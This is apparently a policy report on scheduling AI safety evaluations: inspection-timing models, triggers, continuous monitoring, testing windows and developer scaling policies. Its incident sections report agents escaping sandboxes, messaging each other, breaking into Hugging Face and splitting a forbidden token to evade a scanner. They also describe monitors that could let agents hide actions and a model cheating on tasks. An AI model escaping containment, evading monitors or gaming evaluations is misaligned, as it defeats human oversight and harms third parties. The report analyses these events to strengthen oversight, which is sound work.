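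In this model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random. The firm's effort, which the regulator cannot see, makes high quality more likely. The regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals the firm's quality, and it publishes the result. The firm earns money in proportion to its reputation, which is the public's belief that its quality is high. The regulator commits in advance to a rule for timing inspections, choosing the best one that makes the firm work as hard as it can.

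Effort pays off for the firm only if the next inspection is near enough. The firm discounts later rewards at a rate r, and quality can change before the inspector arrives, at a rate λ. Let k be the cost of effort, and let q = k(r + λ)/λ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when effort is more expensive. The firm keeps working under either of these rules:

- **Fixed dates.** The gap between inspections is at most ln(1/q)/(r + λ).
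- **Random dates.** Inspections come at a constant average rate of at least (r + λ) × q/(1 − q), however long ago the last one was.

If r + λ is 1 per year and q is 0.5, the regulator needs to inspect every 253 days on a fixed schedule, but only once a year on average if the timing is random. Random timing requires fewer inspections because the firm's incentive to work is equally strong every day. With fixed dates, the incentive is weakest just after an inspection and strongest just before the next. The regulator has to make the gap short enough to keep the firm working on the first day, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary on every other day.

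Fixed dates are better when the regulator mainly wants information. Just after an inspection, the regulator already knows the firm's quality, so it would learn very little from a random visit a week later. It learns more by waiting, because its uncertainty grows over time. Fixed dates are also better if the firm has its own reasons to maintain quality.

When both incentives and information matter, the best rule can combine fixed and random timing. After inspecting a firm, the regulator leaves it alone for a set period. At the end of that period, the regulator inspects some of the firms and puts the rest into a pool, from which it picks firms to inspect at random. The length of the period may depend on the firm's last result.

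Several of the assumptions fit AI developers fairly well. Outsiders cannot easily see how much effort a company puts into safety, inspections are expensive, and a published failure can damage the company's reputation. Other assumptions fail, and they affect how far the results carry over:

- **Commitment.** A regulator can commit itself by law, but under a developer-set schedule the company being inspected can change the rule. A regulator with hundreds of firms can also show that it inspects a fixed share of them every year. That is harder with a handful of frontier developers.
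- **Perfect inspections.** In the model an inspection always reveals the true quality. Real capability tests can miss a dangerous ability, as the previous section showed.
- **Slow change.** Quality in the model can't improve overnight. A developer can switch on a neglected monitoring system the day before a review, so announced reviews of such practices are weaker than the model implies.
- **Inspections that cost the firm nothing.** A surprise evaluation that interrupts a training run may be very expensive for a developer.
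- **No sudden disasters.** The regulator's loss depends smoothly on the firm's reputation, so this model, like the inspection formula in the previous section, can't replace the limit from the buffer formula.

Another assumption of the model is that what is being inspected depends on the developer's effort. This is true of safeguards and compliance, but an AI model's capability grows whether or not the developer is careful, and an evaluator mainly wants to know how far it has grown. That favors fixed dates for capability evaluations and risk reports, and some surprise checks for safeguards and everyday compliance. Varas and colleagues point out that teachers make a similar distinction, using surprise quizzes for material that students could cram the night before and scheduled exams for deeper understanding.

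The paper's own example of fixed timing in safety work is the aircraft check that mechanics do every 400 to 600 flight hours. The airline knows when the check is due, but the interval depends on use, not the calendar. A compute trigger works the same way.

*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball 2023) models an employer who fires a worker if an inspection catches them slacking. Periodic inspections are best if the work mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random ones are best if it mainly delays a breakdown. Most safety work is of the second type, so the model supports surprise checks, although no regulator can dismiss a frontier developer as easily as an employer can fire a worker.

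Random timing, however, suits a body that can bind itself to carry out the inspections. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) study an inspector that cannot do this and a firm that has to report its own violations. They find that the inspector gets the most compliance from periodic inspections, which it suspends while the firm is reporting a violation. Embedded evaluators could also make unannounced checks.

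### Which trigger would have caught the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives enough dates to test each type of trigger against a real case.

Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself, with fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI sells. Both models were undergoing routine tests of their cyberattack skills.

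| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees agents leaving messages for one another and gaining internet access against the rules |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a cyber evaluation and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert; responders find a serious compromise and take the affected service offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
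| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19–20 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the incident |

The first warning came 46 days before the break-in. If a developer reviews its research systems at fixed intervals, on dates unrelated to the incident, a quarterly review has about an even chance of falling within those 46 days, and an annual review has about one chance in eight. A 21-day review, as in the earlier example, has to start within the first 25 days to finish before the break-in, which reduces the chances to 27% and 7%.

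A rule based on increases in compute would probably not have started a review either, because the main model was about as large as one OpenAI already had, though it was trained in a different way. A careful estimate of effective compute might have captured some of that difference, but few people would have relied on it.

A release trigger would never have applied to the research prototype. It could have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, but tests of the finished product would probably have missed the problem. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during these cyber tests more than a hundredfold.

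Internal deployment is a less clear case. A rule covering models that staff use for everyday work might have exempted a prototype that a few researchers were studying, but a rule that applied as soon as a model could use tools would have covered it.

A capability evaluation was already running when the agents broke out, so starting another would not have helped. OpenAI needed to review its containment and the models' behavior in training. It later reviewed the records of one training run that had contributed to the prototype and found that agents had probed out of bounds and shared data without permission more often as training went on. A developer that sampled such records at set points in a run might have seen the trend, although OpenAI used improved methods and knew what to look for.

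The incident trigger would most clearly have worked, because warnings came 46, 14 and 6 days before the break-in. The people who saw them had no rule that required a wider review. On 27 June, staff let the activity continue because they recognised that it came from an evaluation. Staff spent 5 and 6 July repairing the system, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not see the significance of the messages between agents. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

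An incident trigger therefore needs rules for stopping and restarting. If an agent gains access that its developer did not intend, the run should stop by default, even if the agent is only trying to pass a test. It should resume only after someone outside the evaluation team has checked whether the fix addresses the cause. In July the evaluations restarted two days after the second alert, and the agents had internet access again a day later.

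Continuous monitoring might also have caught the problem. OpenAI was using automated systems to read what some of its models wrote and did, but this monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs and did not cover every run with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the monitoring was not running on the model involved because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

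OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company expanded that system with knowledge of the incident. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and they had let the evaluation continue after the alert on 27 June.

### Continuous monitoring as a schedule

After the incident, OpenAI set response times in minutes. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity for each token (a small piece of text the model produces). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes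 that the alarm is false.

On paper, this means a pause within about an hour, whereas 23 days passed between the alert of 27 June and OpenAI making the connection with Hugging Face. But the deadline starts only when the system detects something, so a missed action never triggers one.

In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools after the 7 August test result. By November, it was monitoring every internal deployment with tools and most other deployments of its frontier models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

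OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, with large differences between workloads. The percentage is relative to the compute models use when they produce text and take actions under monitoring, not to the whole data center, as The Next Web's phrase "a fifth of the machine" might suggest. Monitoring takes more compute as use rises, whereas an evaluation takes compute each time a developer runs it. A developer that lets its agents work twice as long will need about twice as much compute to monitor them.

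On 20 September, another agent in training got around its internet restrictions and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot. The Business Times' *Another OpenAI sandbox failure lets AI agent reach internet, prompting training pause* (2026) reports that a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and it took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand. Detection had improved a great deal since July, but the company had not made sure it could stop a run quickly.

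A developer that relies on monitoring should set a maximum time between an alert and the stop, and rehearse stopping within that time. OpenAI had not tested whether its stop mechanism worked, which it could have done with a harmless false alarm.

OpenAI also plans to use monitoring findings to decide when to intervene in training. It is setting severity thresholds for bad behavior, which would determine whether it contains the model immediately, corrects the problem during the current run, or waits until the next run. This would give less serious findings a deadline too.

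### Safety cases as a gate

OpenAI now also uses safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI also applies the idea to training runs, before deployment.

When a safety case is required, work can't proceed until the developer has made its argument for safety and somebody has accepted it, whereas a schedule of dates and triggers lets work continue until something starts an evaluation. In OpenAI's November account, models move from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment, and each step requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

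A safety case can also trigger an evaluation when one of its assumptions turns out to be false. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident of 20 September. The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption failed. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and run its own attacks on the system again. Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident.

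A developer can make this systematic by listing each assumption in the safety case, the observation that would disprove it, and the work that must stop if that observation is made. For Heron, the invented model from the first section, one assumption might be that the agents have no internet access. A single successful connection would then suspend the safety case, whatever the model used it for. Staff would not have to debate whether a harmless query counted as an incident, because they would have settled that before training began.

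How well the gate works depends on who can block a run. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and a board committee may oversee them. The company still writes the argument and decides whether to accept it, so by the definitions used here the gate is part of a developer-set schedule. The September case shows that a developer can make a clear argument and still be wrong about a basic fact, which is a reason to have outsiders test the assumptions before the run starts.

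### What monitoring cannot replace

Monitoring shows only what a model does in use, so it can miss abilities that would appear in a capability evaluation, where testers try to get the most out of the model. If none of a developer's employees asks a model for help with a biological weapon, the monitors will record nothing unusual, even if the model could give a lot of help. A thief who copied the model could then use it where the developer has no monitors. The developer therefore still has to run capability evaluations by the dates from the buffer formula, even if monitoring finds nothing unusual.

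Monitors also depend on evidence that may not last. OpenAI's investigators read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that the opportunity to monitor this text may be fragile and recommends monitoring it alongside other safety methods. The paper also asks developers to consider how their development decisions affect what a monitor can see. A training change that makes the reasoning harder to read should therefore count as an event that triggers a new test of the monitors before anyone relies on them again.

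In long tasks, each action may look acceptable while the sequence does not. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, split a forbidden access token into two parts so that a scanner would not recognise it. The company responded with a monitor that follows the whole task. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. That is encouraging, but replaying known failures can't show how the monitor would handle new ones.

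The monitors themselves need evaluation, preferably by outsiders. In a pilot review published on 22 October 2026, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

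## How much time an evaluation needs

When a developer schedules evaluations more often, each one usually gets less time. The worked example allowed 21 days, longer than most outside testers get before a release but too short for the most thorough studies.

### From first access to the final report

An evaluation begins when the tester receives the model, often with a second version that lacks refusal training. Staff connect the model to the test software and look for the prompts and tools that bring out its full ability, a step called elicitation. They then run the tests, bring in experts or human participants if the risk being tested requires them, check the results and write them up.

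During its first year, the AI Security Institute sorted its tests into three levels of effort and gave rough durations for each. The last two rows of the table add examples of how long a public report can take.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | A few days |
| Automated tests plus quality checks and reporting | 1–2 weeks |
| Elicitation by hand, new attacks, some expert testing | 1–2 weeks |
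| Full expert testing and studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |
| METR's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | More than a month after release |
| AISI's report on tests that included Claude Opus 4.5 | 128 days after release |

Checking and reporting can take longer than running the tests, so a schedule based only on how long the tests run will be too short. If each level starts only after the previous one has finished, 21 days may cover the first two but leave no time for the third.

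The two reports appeared long after anyone could have used them to delay a release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates the evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model, to 4 April. AISI's report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), came out on 1 April 2026, partly because it covered four models. It found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. Developers usually hear preliminary results much sooner.

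AISI builds its tests before it has the model. Its staff also document, review and approve the experiments and draft the report in advance, so they only have to tune prompts, tools and attacks once the model arrives. This saves days when time is short, but it works only for tests the team already knows it will need.

### How long outside testers have had

Developers release each major model with a system card that describes the model and the tests run on it. These cards and outside evaluators' own reports sometimes include how long the evaluators had to test the model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects this information. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the entries call for some caution. In the table, CAISI is AISI's American counterpart, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation.

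| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | A week at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
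| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Other sources support several entries. METR confirms that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), citing Anthropic's system cards, reports about a week of access to Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and less than a week for AISI and Apollo Research on Sonnet 4.5. The sources disagree on o3, for which OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks.

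The EU's Code of Practice and AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, both suggest at least 20 business days for most or many evaluations. In the table, only the access window for GPT-5 comes close. It lasted exactly 20 business days, from 10 July to the release on 7 August, but METR delivered preliminary results on 1 August. The other windows are shorter, and they did not grow steadily as models became more capable. But many tests have no published duration, so the table may not represent the whole industry. For example, METR (2026) lists what OpenAI supplied for the June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how long METR had access to the model.

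In September 2026, AISI had no time to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release because Anthropic declined to give it access, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might hold back more models. The American government had told them to wait for its own security review, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. On 12 October, the British AI minister announced that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The access still depends on voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Because that access can be withdrawn, a schedule that relies on one outside tester needs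 a substitute for it.

### Why a short test understates ability

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, but also because of a poor prompt, a broken tool or chance. Telling these causes apart takes time. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build software suited to the model or repeat failed tests, though they can find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of the model's ability.

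In six days with o1-preview, METR found that the model did not exceed the best public model it had already tested, but could not confidently put an upper limit on what o1-preview could do. A developer needs that upper limit to show that a model is below a danger level. Showing that a model can do something is easier, because a single convincing success may be enough.

Better software around a model can greatly change an evaluation's result. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an experimental scaffold (software that gives the model tools and organises its work) more than doubled the model's performance on one automated evaluation. A tester with time for only the standard scaffold would have measured less than half of that performance.

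Short tests also miss rare successes. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a tester who makes 50 attempts has a 60% chance of seeing only failures. It takes about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. An attacker who can easily check whether an attempt worked may keep trying until one does.

Longer tests have a drawback too, because the developer may change the model before the evaluator finishes. The released version may then differ from the tested one.

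More testing time would not fix some problems. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Better tasks would probably help more than two more weeks of testing with the same ones.

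### Results that depend on the computing budget

The limit on how much text a model may process on each task, measured in tokens, can cut it off before it has finished.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much inference compute affects scores. The AISI-led team tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model tried every task ten times and could submit new answers during each attempt. In half the attempts, the model received feedback on whether its answer was right. When the conversation grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. The table compares scores at the usual published compute limit with scores at a much higher limit.

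| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
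| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model learned whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it did not. The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the usual limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on those benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within the usual limit.

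Measured performance on cyberattack tasks depends heavily on the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues also used data from ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. For the best current models, AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold increase equals 2.8 doublings. At a doubling time of 122 days, testing at the lower limit understates the models' abilities by about 342 days of progress, which is more than the fourfold buffer in the worked example allows for.

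The token limit also affects the estimated speed of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in progress was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same correction applied to the 122-day doubling time, the doubling time would fall to 76 days and the permitted gap would fall from 133 days to 41. These figures are only illustrative, because AISI measured the difference on cyber tasks and the 122 days come from METR's broader set.

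A result can therefore go out of date even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a developer tests Heron with 2.5 million tokens per task and finds it safe. A year later the price per token has fallen, and an ordinary customer can afford 50 million tokens per task. The customer can now do things with Heron that the test didn't cover. Each result should state its token limit, and the trigger for larger compute budgets should also apply when falling prices let likely attackers afford them.

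Testing at the largest possible budget every time would be wasteful. AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", which a tester finds by raising the limit until the model stops solving new tasks. This budget would be low for HealthBench and high for hacking. It will also keep rising as models take on longer tasks. By AISI's figures, an agent uses millions of tokens on tasks that take a person an hour, and billions on tasks that take a week.

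### Ways to save time

AISI starts with automated tests and adds manual work only if they produce something concerning or surprising. This saves expert time on models that show little change, but a dangerous model that the automated tests miss gets no manual testing. If the automated tests catch 80% of dangerous models and manual testing catches 90% of those, the two together catch 72%. AISI calls it an open question how well the automated results predict the manual ones. The automated tests should therefore flag models readily, and the schedule has to keep experts free in case they do.

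**Stopping when the estimate is precise enough.** Evaluators often repeat every task a fixed number of times, even when the answer is clear after two or three. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free AISI tool that ends the repetition earlier. As results come in, optstop calculates a 97% credible interval, the range that contains the model's true score with 97% probability. It stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the main experiment) or when more data has stopped narrowing it.

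Pilditch tried this in nine settings, with three ways of scoring and three levels of performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks and ten attempts per task. The software ran every attempt and recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the attempts, 81% on average, and changed the score by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

These savings may not carry over to the most important safety tests. The nine settings used public benchmarks such as school-competition mathematics and writing, and the weakest model scored about 5%. When a score is below 1%, the software requires more data so that it doesn't stop before a rare success. The main experiment had no scores that low, and Pilditch tested this safeguard separately. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Evaluations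 with few, expensive attempts also have fewer attempts to cut. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends a trial in which the full evaluation runs as usual and the tool only reports what it would have saved. If one success would change the decision, a tester could turn off early stopping.

**One analysis for similar models.** A developer can test one model and apply the result to similar ones. In its 2025 GPT-5 system card, OpenAI treated results from the ordinary version as strong proxies for a version that makes several attempts in parallel. But the untested model may differ in a way that changes the result. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts help considerably on some benchmarks, particularly Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Results don't transfer reliably between generations either. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks,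 depending on the test set.

Anthropic pooled results more cautiously for Claude Opus 4.6. It tested several versions saved during training, including some without safeguards, and based its assessment on the highest scores any of them achieved. AISI has considered doing most of its work on an early "proxy" model, which would lengthen the testing window. But it says nobody yet knows how to define when a proxy is "similar enough" to the final one.

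A limited release can also allow more time for testing. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to trusted partners on 26 June 2026, as R&D World reports, and used the preview to test and strengthen the safeguards before general release. Because the partners already had the model, this approach is better suited to testing safeguards against public misuse than to testing whether anyone should have the model at all.

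### Too few testers

A team that handles one model at a time, spending 20 business days on tests and 10 on the report, can cover about eight models a year. McFadyen and colleagues give an incomplete list of twelve models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between April 2025 and April 2026. Evaluating every model from these two developers alone would therefore take more than one such team.

METR's record is close to this estimate. METR lists eight evaluations between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month, all unpaid and six in partnership with a developer. It then added models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and xAI within a few months (METR, 2025), but some of these evaluations were probably much lighter than a full pre-release assessment.

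Demand for evaluations is rising for reasons other than new releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August update to GPT-5.6 Sol that went to ChatGPT while other products kept the July version, so two models shared a name. OpenAI also now requires an alignment evaluation, which tests for harmful aims or behavior, before staff can use models like Astra internally. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are emerging earlier, during development, which will require more tests before release.

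The published access records list the same few outside teams: AISI, CAISI, METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. They can't easily replace one another, because a biology specialist can't take over a cyber evaluation. Even AISI, which NDTV Profit calls the "best-funded government agency" of this kind, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for weeks after an August 2026 incident in which its agents went outside their task and took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume. Whoever sets a schedule should book testers before fixing the date, and reserve some of the testers' time for incidents.

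### Signs that a schedule is too tight

The clearest sign that an evaluation had too little time is a method missing from the system card. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before release. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Readers can look for missing methods by comparing those in a system card with those the developer promised or used last time.

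Another sign is that a developer relies on tests its models have already mastered. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic acknowledged that its cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. Its benchmarks for automated AI research had also become too easy to rule out the next danger level, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative judgment and a survey of 16 employees. Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects in the post *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either assume it has the ability or build better tests. Anthropic did say it was prioritizing harder evaluations. If several system cards in a row use the same too-easy tests, the schedule probably leaves no time to replace them.

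Time pressure can also affect the evaluation software. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. The company saw no significant risk in this case, but warned that hurried staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

A developer may also leave no time to retest after a fix. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to attacks that outside testers had found. AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

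Results dated after a model's release deserve a closer look, but the work may have been finished on time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published its *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model five days later. Anthropic says in the system card that it had already prepared the report by the launch. Developers could show whether each result arrived in time by publishing the date the people who approved the release received it.

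## The schedules developers set for themselves

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. They record how the company chose its own evaluation dates, missed one, and then changed the rule. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with numerical rules but later tied evaluations to events and judgments instead.

### The three-month rule and the three-day overrun

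Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The tests were supposed to leave a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute.

These numbers determine how long the developer has to respond. Suppose effective compute doubles every 60 days, as in the earlier hypothetical example. A sixfold buffer then lasts 155 days. The three-month test comes on day 91, which leaves 64 days to review the result and add safeguards. With only the fourfold trigger, the test would come on day 120 and leave 35 days.

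In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Staff had used the extra days to improve elicitation. In the same announcement, the company extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". According to the policy's changelog, the three-month cycle had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods.

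The other shortfalls Anthropic disclosed suggest that the tests did need work. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several answers. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to show whether the sixfold buffer held. Anthropic considered the risk from all these lapses minimal and did not blame them on a lack of time. It could also have kept a quick automated test every three months and moved only the full assessment to every six.

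Six months was a defensible interval at the speed of progress in 2024. With METR's seven-month doubling time for task length, capability grows about 1.8 times in six months. A developer with a fourfold buffer and 111 days of response time could then wait about ten months between tests. With a doubling time of 122 days, the same developer could wait at most 133 days, as calculated earlier.

The 2024 version also dropped the sixfold buffer, which probably mattered more than the extra three months. Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates of how further training would affect the results, because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature for a precise figure. That assessment was fair, but without a stated buffer, nobody outside the company can calculate whether a six-month interval is short enough.

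### From test intervals to report dates

Anthropic used to tie its risk assessments to individual models. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic introduced risk reports that cover many models and are published on a set schedule.

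Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and contains these timing rules:

| Activity | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report | Every 3–6 months | The previous report |
| Coverage date of the report | At most 30 days before publication | Anthropic chooses the date |
| Off-cycle update on a public model | On release | Anthropic determines that the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analysed |
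| Off-cycle update on an internal model | Within 30 days | Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research |
| External review | Reviewers get the report within a week; Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days of receipt | Submission of the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Compliance review | About once a year | Not stated |
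| Update to the board on reported breaches | Quarterly | The calendar |

Most of these deadlines apply to documents. Version 3.4 sets neither a compute threshold that triggers capability evaluations nor a maximum interval between them. Each risk report has to include evaluation results for the models it covers, so preparing a report will usually involve some testing. But Anthropic could publish on time with results several months old. A limit on the age of the results for each model would prevent this.

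Anthropic added the coverage date in version 3.4 so that report writers would not have to incorporate very recent changes at short notice, which it said would make it easier to be thorough. The policy's introduction still says the reports cover the models "at the time of publication", which no longer matches the detailed rule. But thirty days is an improvement on Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), for which it stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and finished the document 67 days later, on 26 October.

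For internal models, the 30-day deadline for the analysis starts only when Anthropic concludes that a model is significantly more dangerous. If staff use a new model for two months before the company reaches that conclusion, the analysis can appear three months after they began using it without breaking the policy. The policy gives no number for "significantly", but it does require the scheduled reports to cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

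External review of a report is mandatory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. When review is not mandatory, it takes place if Anthropic wants it or the trust requests it, a power the trust has had since April 2026. The trust must also approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

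A compliance reviewer could easily check whether a report came out within six months of the last one. It would be harder to check whether Anthropic was right not to publish an off-cycle update, because that depends on a judgment about risk, and the compliance review covers procedure. At a minimum, the reviewer could ask for a dated record of each internal model Anthropic considered and why it decided against an update. Without that record, the reviewer can't tell whether Anthropic decided that no update was due or never considered the question.

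### How the 2026 reports compare with the promise

Anthropic published its first report under version 3 in February 2026. The second came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the first report appeared when version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the gap was 171 days, which is within Anthropic's six-month limit. Anthropic also used the whole 30-day allowance for the coverage date, which had been added to the policy only a week before 15 July.

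If the third report comes exactly six months after the second, on 14 February 2027, the information in the August report will be 214 days old by then. Capability would have grown 3.4 times since the coverage date if it doubles every 122 days, or 5.3 times if it doubles every 89 days. A fourfold buffer would have 30 days left at the slower rate, but at the faster rate it would have run out 36 days before the third report. With a three-month cycle, the information would be at most 122 days old, and capability would have grown at most 2.0 times at the slower rate or 2.6 times at the faster rate.

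An off-cycle update or a system card can provide newer information than a scheduled report, which matters when a developer finishes models in quick succession. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training of an unreleased Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. The August report includes Model 2, but the other two were finished too late for it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Thezvi adds that a month-old coverage date would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like "quite a while".

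Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These estimates are self-reported, some from informal polls, and may be far too high. Still, off-cycle updates are meant to capture changes like a doubling within months.

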